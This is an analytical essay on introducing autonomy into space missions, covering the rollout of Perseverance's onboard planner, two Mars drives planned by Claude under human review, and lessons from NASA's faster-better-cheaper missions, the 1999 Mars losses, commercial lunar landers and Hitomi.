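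Even hardware tests need careful reading. When the Astrobee robot flew inside the space station, its first attempt to redock under learned control triggered a safe recovery. An operator had to start the second attempt, which succeeded. A study of formation flying used eight craft floating on cushions of air, but they followed routes engineers had calculated beforehand, so the learned program never controlled them during the test.

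## Putting new autonomy into service step by step

JPL's engineers began work on Perseverance's onboard planner in 2016 and gave it control of the rover on 5 October 2023, more than two and a half years after landing. The mission needed evidence from the real rover as well as tests on Earth, and more than 150 people had to learn a new way to plan a day on Mars while still using the old one.

### What the planner schedules

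*The Mars 2020 On-Board Planner* (Gaines, 2022) describes an example Martian day. The rover wakes, receives instructions from Earth and does some maintenance. It takes pictures and measurements, drives, photographs its new surroundings, transmits data and takes more measurements. It sleeps in between, because being awake uses more power than its generator supplies. Warming the motors takes more time and energy in the cold morning.

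Under the old method, people on Earth scheduled each of these steps, including the heating and the naps. A JPL comparison shows that the cleanup commands in these fixed schedules ran whether or not they were needed.

Suppose Perseverance has about 40 minutes of photography to do at noon, before a drive. Operators add 20 minutes of margin and 10 of cleanup, so the drive starts at 13:10. If the photography takes only 30 minutes, the rover sits idle for 40. Perseverance covers about 93 metres an hour in its obstacle-avoidance mode, according to Maimone and colleagues, so starting at 12:30 would add about 62 metres if the drive still had to end at the same time.

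With the planner, operators send conditions instead of clock times. They specify when an activity may start, how long it should take, what it depends on and how much energy must remain. The planner then builds the schedule on board. According to Chien, it runs again when a new plan takes effect, the rover wakes, an activity fails, or an activity ends much earlier or later than expected. It also revises the schedule about once an hour while the rover is awake.

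To save computing time, the planner never moves an activity it has already placed, which can produce a poor schedule. Suppose operators want a one-hour drilling test at any time between noon and 15:00, and a lower-priority one-hour measurement that must start at noon. If the planner puts the drilling at noon, it drops the measurement, although both would have fit. Operators can find such cases by running the same code on Earth, and can fix this one by not letting the drilling start before 13:00.

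Less margin also means less protection against delays. If photography runs long, it might push the drive past its latest allowed start time. Operators therefore set a cutoff on photography, so the rover loses a few pictures instead of the drive.

### From half an hour to a full Martian day

The mission originally hoped to use the planner within 90 days of landing. That goal appears on a scorecard published by Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, who leads the planner's work in operations. Even before the landing, though, its use was uncertain. *Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover* discusses what the software would achieve "if deployed". In the end, the mission landed with the old method and introduced the planner in these steps:

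| Date | Place | Step |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Test rover on Earth | The planner runs a plan made up mainly of remote measurements |
| November 2022 | Test rover on Earth | It runs a drive for the first time, and staff plan again from the results |
| May to July 2023 | Mars | Three trials, the last covering a full Martian day |
| 2 to 14 August 2023 | Test rover on Earth | Staff rehearse the whole planning process |
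| 25 August 2023 | Mission operations | Operators begin to plan with conditions instead of fixed times |
| 5 October 2023 | Mars | The planner takes over, keeping activities in a fixed order |
| Later | Mars | The planner may reorder activities and add optional ones |

The first trial on Mars lasted about 30 minutes. The planner scheduled dummy activities that moved no part of the rover. It started some early and some late, aborted those that ran too long, and then handed back control. If a fault had occurred, the mission would probably have lost part of an afternoon.

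The second trial also used dummy activities, but the planner now put the rover to sleep, woke it, handled radio sessions and heated equipment, even while the main computer was asleep. These functions carried their own risks. The rover could fail to wake for a radio session, which would alarm its operators, or drain its battery by heating the wrong motor all night. Using dummy activities let the team test these functions without also risking an arm or a wheel.

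In the third trial, the planner controlled the rover for a full Martian day of real science and engineering work. Waldram explains that most of the earlier testing had used software simulators, so the trials had to show that those results applied to the rover itself. But engineers had written the three plans well in advance and fitted them into the old process, so the trials gave little evidence of whether an ordinary shift could write a good plan by a deadline.

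The August rehearsal filled that gap. Staff worked to real deadlines with the real tools, sent their plans to the test rover, and planned its next day from the data it returned. JPL has rarely attempted a rehearsal on this scale while a rover was working on Mars, and the team had to fit this one into its "off days". The rehearsal fully met 18 of its 19 objectives. The exception involved heating that had to continue from one plan into the next.

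Each step added only a few new hazards, so when something went wrong, engineers had few possible causes to check. The steps were much less useful for estimating how often the planner would fail. Software that failed one time in five would still get through three trials without a failure about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

### Training, and features left switched off

From February to May 2023, the planner's team met the instrument teams every week to work out how each instrument would operate. In July, more than 150 staff took a seven-session course totaling over ten hours. The course took roughly 1,500 hours of staff time, less than one person's working year, which is a small amount for a mission that cost billions of dollars.

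The mission also created a temporary job, the planner chair, for an expert who sat in on planning, checked the new products and explained what the rover had done. After about six months, other engineers took over these duties. Staff also practised switching from the old method to the new one and back.

Scientists worried that software would rearrange their observations. The team told them that the planner could change the time of an activity but never its content, and that scientists still set the times when it was allowed. It also argued that the energy savings would matter more each year, because the rover's nuclear generator gradually loses power.

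A working group reviewed everything operators did under the old method and listed the tasks the planner could not yet handle. Leaving even one common task on that list would have forced the mission to keep both methods permanently. Staff would then have needed training in both and procedures for switching between them, and the chance of sending a wrong command would have risen. The group required a "minimum viable product" that covered each task without overburdening operators, even if it did so inelegantly.

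The team applied the same reasoning to individual features and left several finished ones switched off. The flight software can optimise the amount of data collected, stretch an activity to fill spare time, aim for a preferred time of day, pause work for a radio session, and choose between alternative versions of an activity. Waldram writes that the features' benefit to operations did not exceed the cost of checking them, building tools for them and rehearsing their use. Engineers had already written the code, so only these remaining costs counted.

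Some equipment doesn't suit flexible scheduling. Switching a heater on the sample-handling arm puts extra load on the arm, which could upset its force sensor, trigger fault protection or cause damage. Operators therefore keep the rover awake through several activities when the planner would otherwise let it sleep. SHERLOC, an instrument that looks for organic compounds, works within a narrow range of temperatures, and Waldram reports that it tolerates flexible heating poorly. Chien describes a benefit for the same instrument, since the planner can start heating later on a warm day and avoid overshooting the best temperature. These accounts can both be true, and a reviewer needs both to judge how well the planner suits SHERLOC.

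### Relaxing the limits

In its first release, the planner could start activities early or late and make them longer or shorter, but it had to keep them in order. Because the order was fixed, operators could still read the day from top to bottom and easily spot odd behaviour. The release recovered much of the wasted energy, but the fixed order stopped the rover from using all of it for extra work. Apart from urgent corrections, the team's priority after October 2023 was to lift the ordering restrictions.

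The second release lets the planner reorder activities within limits that operators set. The planner can start a drive as soon as the earlier work is finished and the motors are warm, and extend the drive while the battery allows. Operators don't let the battery fall below 40 per cent, and separate commands can stop a drive that drains it too far.

Operators can also mark activities as optional, to run only if time and energy are left over. Weather observations suit this well because the rover makes them at the same time on most days and they usually fit. One optional film of dust devils ran two hours earlier than planned, which happened to be a better time to see them.

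Saved energy is hard to use. The battery can hold only so much, and once it is nearly full the planner keeps the rover's computer running to avoid overcharging it. Operators also plan from a pessimistic energy model, so they ask for less work than the rover could do. Better models, more optional activities and letting the battery run lower all help. These limits are also why the finding that Curiosity's activities under-ran by 28 per cent did not mean the rover would do 28 per cent more science.

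### Anomalies and the old method

From the time the planner took over until March 2025, the mission filed 159 anomaly reports, 25 of which concerned the new way of working. That count is deliberately broad and includes the planner's tools and procedures on Earth. Only six of the 25 involved failed activities. Waldram attributes three and a half of these six to errors in the heating rules, one and a half to the flight software and one to a process on the ground (the halves reflect shared causes). New scripts generated the heating rules, and the people who had to check the output by hand sometimes missed mistakes.

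Staff caught far more problems on the ground than on Mars, which is encouraging. But a share of 16 per cent does not show whether the planner made the mission safer or more dangerous. That would require comparing the number of reports per plan before and after October 2023, for similar work. The old method also had failures, and some of the 159 reports may describe faults that would have happened under either method.

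None of the 25 reports led the mission to stop using the planner. The mission went back to the old method only for a software update and for solar conjunction, when the Sun lies between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio contact. It probably preferred simple, predictable instructions during conjunction because nobody could step in, even though a rover out of contact might seem to need autonomy most.

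By December 2025, according to Chien, the planner had run more than 400 plans covering over 700 Martian days and carried out more than 12,000 activities. It was also in control in July 2024, when the rover drilled a rock called Cheyava Falls and collected a sample that may preserve signs of ancient microbial life. The mission was therefore trusting the planner with its most valuable work within ten months.

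### How much more science?

Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that a paper found a rise of more than 10 per cent in the rover's science productivity. The figure is plausible, though higher than the 7.7 per cent that optional activities added to the planned work. "Science productivity" has no standard unit, so the size of the gain depends on what one counts and which baseline one uses.

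The planner's own record shows how much the choice of measure matters. These rates come from the totals that Waldram gave for January 2025 and Chien gave for September 2025:

| Measure | October 2023 to January 2025 (429 Martian days) | January to September 2025 (227 Martian days) |
|---|---|---|
| Activities per day | 18.2 | 17.9 |
| Pictures per day | about 160 | about 150 |
| Distance per day | 30 m | 19 m |
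| Rock cores per 100 days | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The rover used the same planner throughout. Its productivity fell by a third when measured by distance but almost doubled when measured by rock cores, probably because it stopped more often to drill in the second period. A simple comparison of the years before and after October 2023 would also fail to isolate the software's effect, because the terrain and the goals changed at the same time.

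Counting extra activities avoids some of this, but it counts a routine weather reading the same as a rock core. Idle time is easier to measure, and Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) report in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* that it has fallen significantly. But reducing idle time has little value if the scientists are still waiting for pictures from the last drive.

Another option is to count the days that move the mission forward. *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility* (2024) reports that nearly half the days in Perseverance's first three science campaigns did not. This measure would capture the recharging days that the planner saves, which Chien thinks matter most. If a piece of work used to take eleven days, one of them for recharging, and now takes ten, the rover does 10 per cent more per day on average,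 even though it does no more on any working day.

The fairest comparison would take the plans that the planner ran and calculate what a fixed schedule would have achieved with the same activities, temperatures and actual durations. This holds the terrain and goals constant, but it still relies on a guess about how operators would have written the fixed schedule, and the planner's developers are best placed to make that guess. Anyone who wants to use the 10 per cent as the gain, g, for another mission would need to know which of these comparisons it came from.

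### Two drives planned by Claude

The planner schedules Perseverance's drives, but people normally choose the routes. The exceptions were the two drives of December 2025, which Anthropic's Claude planned from orbital images and slope data. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, engineers also gave the model data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own draft, and wrote the commands in the rover's command language.

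Engineers checked the commands in a simulated rover, which the mission uses every day to predict the real rover's positions and any hazards along the way. The more than 500,000 telemetry variables are little evidence of safety, because they are readings from a single predicted drive, not 500,000 different drives.

A simulation also depends on its map of the ground. In autumn 2024, human planners expected an easy climb up a slope called Summerland Trail, because it was only moderately steep and looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. The ground was so loose that faults stopped many drives. A route from Claude could fail in the same way after passing every check on Earth, and the rover would then have to rely on its onboard wheel-slip limits.

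During the human review, the drivers divided the route more finely at a narrow corridor, where pictures from the rover's own cameras showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital pictures did. Anthropic says that Claude had not seen those ground-level pictures, whereas JPL says that the AI used the same imagery as human planners. Human planners normally use both kinds, so JPL was perhaps referring only to the orbital pictures. The correction was minor, but it relied on information that the model lacked and could not have obtained by checking its own work.

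Perseverance completed both drives, of 210 and 246 metres. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows the planned and actual routes of the second drive side by side. The drives show that a general-purpose model can produce a route in a form the rover accepts, and that the work can fit into a real planning process, both of which were far from certain a few years earlier.

The two drives show very little about how often a route planned by Claude would be dangerous. Two successes support only the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 78 per cent (1 − √0.05 ≈ 0.78). Even that limit is optimistic, because the drives were two days apart on similar ground. The drives also relied on the simulator, the human reviewers and the rover's own obstacle avoidance, so nobody can tell from the outcome whether Claude's route would have been safe without them.

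Later use could not have added much evidence by now either. Perseverance had driven 42.3 km by 11 December 2025. It passed the off-world distance record of about 45.2 km on 11 October 2026, the date given in JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). Even if Claude had planned every drive between those dates, it would have planned less than 3 km.

JPL could learn much more from past drives. It could have the model replan several hundred of them, using only the data available at the time, and have experienced drivers grade each route without knowing whether a person or the model planned it. If none of 200 routes from the model contained a dangerous error, the team could claim a rate of such errors below about 1.5 per cent. The test would take staff time but put nothing on Mars at risk.

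The main benefit claimed so far is speed. According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that Claude would halve route-planning time. How much this helps depends on whether route planning delays the day's plan. Planning a day took 6.5 hours on average in early 2025, against a goal of five, and much of that time goes to other work, including the checks that an AI-planned route still needs.

Reviewers may also become less vigilant as the AI improves. If one AI route in 50 is dangerous and reviewers catch 95 per cent of those, one dangerous route reaches the rover for every 1,000 the AI plans. Suppose the model then improves until only one route in 100 is dangerous, but the reviewers have seen so many good routes that they catch only 70 per cent of the bad ones. Three dangerous routes per 1,000 now reach the rover, so driving has become more dangerous even though the model is better. A team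 could measure how many bad routes its reviewers catch by occasionally slipping a deliberately bad one into the review.

### When to start, when to go back, and what seven years cost

The planner took over about 840 Martian days later than the 90-day goal. If it adds 10 per cent to the rover's scientific output, the mission lost about 84 days' worth of science to the delay. But the delay let the rover complete its primary mission first and let engineers test the planner on hundreds of real plans.

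If the rover had about 3,000 useful days ahead of it, losing 84 of them to the delay was equivalent to a 2.8 per cent chance of losing the rover. The delay was worthwhile only if starting early would have raised the chance of losing the rover by at least 2.8 percentage points. If losing the rover would also have caused wider harm worth twice its remaining value, an increase of one percentage point would be enough. Software that had never run through a Martian winter could plausibly have added one point, so the delay looks defensible, though not obviously right.

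Reaching the extended mission doesn't always lower the stakes. NASA has asked for more than another decade of work from Perseverance, which must still work when a future lander comes for its samples. Maimone and colleagues report that this requirement makes the project more cautious about changing the rover's software. Perseverance's team sent two small in-flight patches in nearly five years, or one every 30 months, while Curiosity's team averaged one every nine months over that rover's first ten years.

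A team also has to decide in advance what would make it go back. Some triggers are obvious, such as any activity that breaks a hardware limit or a fault engineers cannot reproduce on Earth. Smaller faults are each likely to seem tolerable on their own, so the team needs to agree on a number, using the normal rate as a guide. Perseverance had about six failed activities linked to the new method in its first 257 plans. At that rate, three or more would occur in a run of 20 plans only about 1 per cent of the time, so three would be good reason to suspect something had changed.

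The old method is useful as a fallback only while people can still operate it. The mission's team gets some practice when Perseverance occasionally returns to it for conjunction and software updates, but the mission chose not to maintain two full systems indefinitely. Going back will become riskier as experienced staff leave. Between September 2024 and December 2025, 25 people left the robotic operations team, and because of budget cuts the mission could replace only 40 per cent of them.

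The planner took seven years, nearly five of them before landing, while the rover was still in development or on its way. Testing and rollout took two years, from October 2021 to October 2023. A second mission with a similar rover could probably shorten both phases, because the scheduling method, the training course and the list of awkward cases already exist.

A shortage of test equipment can delay new autonomy as much as the software can. When JPL prepared a major driving update for Perseverance, engineers had removed some wheel motors from the test rover to find out how long they would last, so the team could not finish its tests in time. It installed the update in August 2025 but left the new features it had not retested switched off. It was still testing some of them at the end of the year. This approach lets a team keep to its schedule without relying on untested code.

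Seven years would be far too long for a tool like Claude, since AI companies release new models every few months. The planner had to run on the rover's slow computer, where any change needs a careful update. A route-planning model runs on Earth, so JPL can replace it without changing the flight software. But a new version may make mistakes that the old one did not, so the team would have to repeat the test on past drives for every new model before letting it draft a real drive.

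## Judging the choice after failures and across many missions

People tend to judge the decisions behind a mission by its result, so the same choice to fly a new technique looks reckless after a crash and shrewd after a success. An agency that learns this way will drop good techniques after one unlucky loss and keep bad ones that happened to work.

### Bad luck and bad decisions

A decision is good if it was the best choice given what the team knew at the time, or could have found out at a reasonable cost. In the worked example with $2,000 million of wider harm, adopting a program with a 2 per cent chance of destroying the mission gained about $24 million on average. An agency that made this choice fifty times should expect to lose about one spacecraft to the program, and that loss would not make the choice wrong. A manager who accepts a failure estimate of 1 in 100,000 without evidence has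 decided badly, even if the mission succeeds.

A single mission's result is weak evidence of whether the decision behind it was good. Suppose half of an agency's teams are careful and have a 95 per cent chance of success, while the other half are careless and have an 85 per cent chance. If each group flies 100 missions, the careful teams lose 5 on average and the careless teams lose 15, so a quarter of the failures come from careful teams. A success is even weaker evidence than a failure. The careless teams account for 85 of the 180 successes, so a success raises the chance that a team was careful only from 50 to 53 per cent.

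Investigators can judge a team's choice better because they can see which tests it skipped and what it knew, but hindsight can bias them. One way to correct for this is to check whether successful missions had the same odd readings, staff shortages and skipped tests. If they did, those problems explain less of the failure than they seem to.

### One large mission or ten small ones

Suppose an agency can fly one large mission with a 95 per cent chance of success, or ten small ones, each with a 70 per cent chance of success and a tenth of the planned science. On average, seven of the ten succeed. The chance of exactly four successes is 210 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.037, where 210 is the number of ways to pick four missions from ten. Adding the chances of three, two, one and none gives about 0.047, so the agency has about a 5 per cent chance of four successes or fewer.

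This assumes that the missions fail independently. The last row below adds a 10 per cent chance that all ten carry the same fatal flaw, such as a bug in shared software.

| Plan | Average share of the planned science | Chance of losing more than half | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large mission at 95% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Ten independent missions at 70% | 70% | 5% | about 1 in 170,000 |
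| Ten missions that may share a flaw | 63% | 14% | 10% |

If small missions fail independently, the agency is very unlikely to lose all of them, but a modest chance of a shared flaw makes a total loss twice as likely as with the single large mission. Launching the small missions one at a time helps, because engineers may find the flaw after the first failure in time to fix the others.

The small missions also return less science on average, so they are worth choosing mainly if they are cheap. For the same money, the agency has to plan at least 36 per cent more science from them than from the large mission (95/70 ≈ 1.36), or 51 per cent more if they might share a flaw. It should also expect three losses from the ten small missions and 0.05 from the large one. The small missions therefore do less wider harm only if each loss does less than a sixtieth as much as losing the large mission would,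 so an agency that treats every small loss as a scandal should not choose them.

### Sixteen cheap missions

Daniel Goldin became NASA Administrator in 1992 and asked for many small, quick missions in place of a few large ones, under the slogan "faster, better, cheaper". *Faster, Better, Cheaper Revisited* (Ward, 2010) counts 16 of these missions, ten of which succeeded. All 16 together cost less than Cassini, a single large probe to Saturn. NEAR, which orbited the asteroid Eros, cost $122 million, compared with an original estimate of $200 million. Mars Pathfinder put a rover on Mars for a fifteenth of what NASA had spent on its Viking mission two decades earlier.

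Ten successes in 16 missions is an ordinary result if each mission has a 70 per cent chance of success, since ten or fewer would succeed about a third of the time. But the order is unusual, with nine successes in the first ten missions and only one in the last six. If the ten successes had fallen at random among the 16 missions, nine or more would have been in the first ten less than 1 per cent of the time. Ward chose where to split the list after seeing the results, so the true probability is somewhat higher, but something had probably changed.

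Tony Spear, who managed Pathfinder and then reviewed the whole "faster, better, cheaper" policy for Goldin, argues in *NASA FBC Task Final Report* (2000) that the early missions had goals that fitted their budgets fairly well. For some later missions, in his view, NASA set the cost caps too low while funding fluctuated and requirements grew.

Goldin defended NASA's record at a Senate hearing in March 2000, saying that it had launched 146 payloads worth $18 billion since 1992 and lost ten, worth about half a billion (Senate Commerce Committee, *NASA Management Problems*, 2003). He described the loss as less than 3 per cent of the payloads, but that was the share of their value, and NASA had lost 7 per cent of them by number. The 3 per cent figure also covers every kind of mission, so the expensive ones dominate it. NASA's *Enhancing Mission Success* (2000) gives a success rate of about two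 in three for the missions that pushed the new approach furthest.

### How NASA lost two Mars missions in 1999

Three of the six failures happened at Mars within ten weeks. Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, disappeared on 23 September 1999. Sunlight pushed unevenly on its single solar panel, so its flywheels had to spin ever faster to hold it steady, and thrusters fired occasionally to let them slow down. Each firing nudged the spacecraft slightly off course. A program on the ground reported the nudges in pound-seconds, but the navigation software treated them as newton-seconds, so it underestimated each one by a factor of 4.45.

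The errors built up over nine months. Navigators had aimed for the spacecraft to pass 226 km above Mars, and it could survive as low as 80 km. An hour before arrival, they calculated that it might pass as low as 110 km, but it passed at about 57 km.

NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) lists several chances to catch the mistake:

- The written specification required metric units, but nobody seems to have tested the program from end to end against it.
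- Navigators noticed in April that the figures looked wrong, but they raised the matter by email and never put it into the formal system for tracking problems.
- The spacecraft calculated the nudges correctly and sent the results to Earth. The navigators did not know this until long after launch, perhaps because they assumed that the craft was much like an earlier orbiter.
- An extra course correction could have raised the path, and the team discussed one shortly before arrival, but nobody had prepared it.

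These four safeguards were not fully independent, because the same shortage of people weakened several of them. A team leader and one navigator handled the orbiter's navigation, in an operations group that was running three missions. They had joined shortly before launch and had little training on the spacecraft. The team's attitude was also a problem. According to the Los Angeles Times' *String of Missteps Doomed Orbiter; JPL Found at Fault*, the board found a widespread belief on the team that "orbiting Mars is routine".

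NASA lost contact with Mars Polar Lander on 3 December, along with two small probes called Deep Space 2 travelling with it. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) concludes that the lander's software probably registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as touchdown and shut off the engines while the lander was still in the air. Nobody had written a requirement to ignore such false signals. A test of the whole lander could have revealed the problem, but engineers had wired the touchdown sensors incorrectly for that test and did not repeat it after correcting the wiring.

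The lander had no way to transmit during its descent, so this cause is only the most probable one. Three weeks before the landing, the first board had reported on the orbiter and advised the lander's team to check its units of measurement, navigation and fuel-line heating, but the probable fault was in none of these.

### Technology, staffing or missing checks

The inquiries attributed the failures mainly to causes other than new technology. Spear blamed most of the decade's failures on poor communication and on mistakes in engineering and management. He had a reason to defend the policy because he had run one of its great successes, but the independent team, led by the retired Lockheed Martin executive Thomas Young, agreed that NASA should accept the risk of valuable new technology, though not the risk of skipping sound practice. Deep Space 2 is a partial exception. Investigators found no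 probable cause for the silence of its new probes, so they could not rule out the technology as the cause, but they did conclude that the probes had not been tested enough to be ready for launch.

Young's team compared the two 1999 losses with four other missions. It treated the Climate Orbiter and the Polar Lander as one project, Mars '98, because NASA had managed and paid for them together.

| Project | Development cost (1999 dollars) | Margins of money, time and weight | Project manager | Result |
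|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Global Surveyor | about $250m, counting inherited parts | Adequate | Experienced | Success |
| Mars Pathfinder | about $200m | Adequate | Experienced | Success |
| Deep Space 1 | Not given | Inadequate, then relieved | Inexperienced, with help from senior managers | Success |
| Mars '98 | about $190m for two spacecraft | Inadequate | Inexperienced, with little help | Both lost |
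| Deep Space 2 | Not given | Inadequate | Inexperienced, with little help | Both probes lost |

Mars '98 carried about three times as much science as Pathfinder at a slightly lower cost, and Young's team judged that it needed at least 30 per cent more funding. The launch date, the rocket, the science and the cost were all fixed, so when the work proved harder than expected, the project could only cut its margin, which raised the risk.

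In the table, the better-funded projects also had experienced managers, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of funding and experience. Deep Space 1 is the most informative case. It carried twelve new technologies and started with thin margins and an inexperienced manager, but it had no planetary launch window to meet. NASA let it launch several months late and drop some of its goals, and it succeeded. This suggests that new technology is manageable when the schedule can move, but dangerous when it competes with testing for money.

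Misunderstanding between NASA headquarters and JPL made the shortage worse. JPL took headquarters' objectives and constraints as orders that left no room for a higher cost, and headquarters took JPL's enthusiastic reply as agreement that the plan was feasible. Meanwhile, the number of flight projects JPL ran at a time had grown within three years from one to four to between ten and fifteen. NASA cut its civil service staff by 24 per cent between 1993 and 1999.

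### Was the policy a failure?

Ward argues that an agency should count successes per dollar, because money is the only real limit on how often it can try. By that measure, ten successes for less than the price of one traditional mission is a bargain, despite the failures. Dillon and Madsen (2015), in *Faster-Better-Cheaper Projects*, reach a similar view by counting scientific papers. The cheap missions produced more papers per dollar than other missions, and more papers weighted by citations. They think the stigma of the failures keeps NASA from learning from the period.

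The Los Angeles Times editorial *NASA, We Have a Problem* (2000) counters that when NASA decided to accept more failures, it did not account for lost public confidence, disillusioned scientists and weaker support in Congress. These harms make up L, the loss beyond the mission, and leaving L out is the main weakness in counting successes per dollar. Ward says that 10,000 extra failures would be financially worthwhile if they added nothing to the total cost, but no legislature would keep funding them.

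Both money and the rarity of launch opportunities to Mars limit the number of attempts. The Mars missions were not independent, since NASA had planned to relay the Polar Lander's data through the Climate Orbiter, although another orbiter could have done this instead.

The evidence suggests the policy was better than its reputation. Small, cheap missions worked well while their goals matched their budgets, and the losses came in a cluster after NASA had cut the budgets further. The later success of Phoenix supports this. NASA had planned to fly a lander similar to the Polar Lander in 2001, but cancelled it and put it into storage. After much more testing, it flew as Phoenix and landed safely on Mars in May 2008. The basic design was sound enough but had needed more checking.

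### The rules that followed

By March 2000 NASA had four sets of findings, on the orbiter, the Mars programme, the cheap missions in general and the Space Shuttle. A team of 42 senior staff merged 165 recommendations into 17 actions on matters such as training, risk management, software and reviews. NASA also sent "Red Teams" of outside experts to examine each mission before launch, and some teams demanded extra tests.

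In its second report, published under the motto "Mission Success First" (NASA, 2000), the orbiter board recommended that each project set its minimum goals early, estimate their cost without a predefined cap, and consider cancelling if the money fell short. It also recommended proving risky technologies on demonstration flights, such as those of the New Millennium Program, before science missions relied on them. Young's team added that spacecraft should transmit during critical events, so that engineers can learn from a failure, and that projects should not launch until they are ready.

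These rules address the causes that the inquiries found, and most would have helped the 1999 missions. But some depend on continued funding. The New Millennium Program's flights were supposed to make it affordable for projects to show that their technology was mature. Congress later stopped funding the program, but projects still had to meet that requirement.

### Commercial landers and small satellites

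NASA is now trying a similar approach on the Moon. Since 2018 it has paid companies to carry its instruments there on landers that the companies design and operate. Foust (2026), in *Dodging bullets and firing blanks*, reports that one of the four missions flown by October 2026, Firefly's Blue Ghost 1, was fully successful. Two landers from Intuitive Machines toppled over on landing, and Astrobotic's Peregrine had a propulsion fault soon after launch and never attempted to land.

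If each lander had a 70 per cent chance of success, four attempts would produce at most one success about 8 per cent of the time. With a 50 per cent chance, that would happen about 31 per cent of the time. The record therefore suggests that the true chance was below 70 per cent for these first attempts, but four flights are too few to estimate it precisely. The two landers that toppled were also not independent, since they shared a tall design, came from the same company, and both had trouble with the laser instruments that measure height above the ground.

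The price of landings is rising. *NASA unveils four new missions* (Kovac, 2026) reports that NASA will pay $600 million for four more, or $150 million each. At that price, each success will cost $600 million if one in four landings succeeds, or about $214 million if seven in ten do.

NASA at first described the programme as taking "shots on goal" and accepted that some missions would fail. Foust reports that it now wants more reliability because it is counting on landers to prepare a base, with ten landings planned for 2028. The change makes sense because having many missions protects an agency only when one can replace another. If each of the ten landers had a 70 per cent chance of success and carried interchangeable cargo, the chance of at least four deliveries would be about 99 per cent. If the base needed four particular deliveries, the chance that all four arrived would be 0.7⁴, or 24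 per cent.

Reusing a good design should help, but every copy will also have any hidden flaw in that design. Firefly is using Blue Ghost again, and *Private Blue Ghost moon lander passes critical review ahead of 2029 launch* (Dinner, 2026) reports progress on one bound for the lunar south pole.

The cheapest science spacecraft have a poor record too. Stephen Jacklin of NASA's Ames Research Center found in *Small-Satellite Mission Failure Rates* (2019) that 41 per cent of small satellite missions launched between 2000 and 2016 failed wholly or partly, including about 6 per cent lost in launch failures. The overall failure rate was 29 per cent up to 2008 and 43 per cent afterwards, when launches were more frequent. Many of the later satellites came from first-time builders, including student teams, so these figures would overstate the risk for an experienced builder.

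NASA's SIMPLEx programme flies planetary science missions on very small budgets, and it lost its first three. Q-PACE never made contact after its launch in 2021. LunaH-Map could not start its engine in 2022 and missed its orbit around the Moon. Controllers lost contact with Lunar Trailblazer, a Class D orbiter, the day after its launch in February 2025, apparently because its solar panels were not facing the Sun. If each mission had a 70 per cent chance of success, all three would fail less than 3 per cent of the time. They had different designs and faults, and what they had in common was mostly a small budget. Planners who assume a 70 per cent chance for missions this cheap are probably too hopeful, and the missions have to be worth flying at a lower chance of success.

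### How Japan lost Hitomi

Costly missions can fail through equally basic mistakes. Hitomi, an X-ray telescope that JAXA, the Japanese space agency, launched in February 2016, cost Japan about 31 billion yen, or roughly $290 million. It broke apart five weeks later. (Goddard's list of missions gives it its earlier name, ASTRO-H.)

After a routine turn on 26 March, the gyroscope system wrongly indicated that Hitomi was rotating at about 22 degrees an hour. A star-tracking camera would normally have corrected this, but the software rejected the camera's readings because they differed too much from the gyroscope estimate. Hitomi then used its wheels to counter the nonexistent rotation, which made it start to turn. The spacecraft had a separate Sun sensor, but its fault protection calculated the Sun's position from the same wrong estimate and so did not detect the problem.

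At 22 degrees an hour, a full turn takes more than sixteen hours, which is too slow to damage anything. But when the wheels neared their limit, the software switched to thrusters, using settings that operators had sent up four weeks earlier without testing them properly. The settings were wrong, and the thrusters spun Hitomi faster until its solar panels broke off.

The gyroscope error at that moment was partly bad luck. Using one estimate for both steering and protection was a design choice that reviewers could have questioned beforehand. Sending untested settings for an emergency system was a bad decision regardless of the outcome, because a simulator run would have cost almost nothing compared with the telescope. If the gyroscopes had worked properly that day, the settings would still have been wrong, but probably nobody would have noticed.

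Hitomi also shows why an agency should judge a technique separately from the mission that carries it. The telescope had a new kind of detector, which measures an X-ray by the tiny rise in temperature it causes. Japan had launched such a detector twice before. A rocket failure destroyed the first in 2000, and the second lost its liquid helium coolant within weeks of launch in 2005. On Hitomi, the detector worked very well until the spacecraft failed. Judged by its missions, the detector had failed all three times, but it caused none of the losses. JAXA and NASA flew it again in 2023 on the XRISM telescope, where it works, although a door that failed to open blocks some of the X-rays.

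### Lucky escapes

A near miss is an event that avoided failure by luck. It should worry an agency almost as much as a failure. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested whether it does in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008).

In one experiment, people including NASA staff, contractors and students read about a manager of a robotic mission who, under time pressure, skipped a review and left a possible design flaw unexamined. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions of the story, but the outcomes differed. In the first, the mission succeeded. In the second, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the Sun happened to be in a favourable position. In the third, the Sun was in the wrong place and the spacecraft was lost. Readers rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and the unlucky manager lower, although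 the lucky and unlucky cases differed only in the position of the Sun.

In another experiment, people controlling a simulated Mars rover decided whether to drive on through a likely dust storm or wait. Those who learned that earlier drives through such storms had caused no damage were more willing to drive, although everyone was given the same odds of damage. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the earlier successes made the storm feel less dangerous.

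These experiments involved no real spacecraft, so they cannot show how large the effect is in a working project. Also, when nobody knows the odds of failure in a real project, past survival is some evidence of safety. But the results match what happened with the Shuttle, whose managers took each flight that survived eroded seals as a reason to accept the erosion.

Counting near misses gives a better estimate of risk than counting losses alone. Suppose a technique flies ten times without a loss, but four of the flights have a fault with an even chance of causing one. The chance of avoiding a loss on all four is 1 in 16. Counting only losses gives a failure rate of zero, while counting each fault as half a loss gives 2 in 10.

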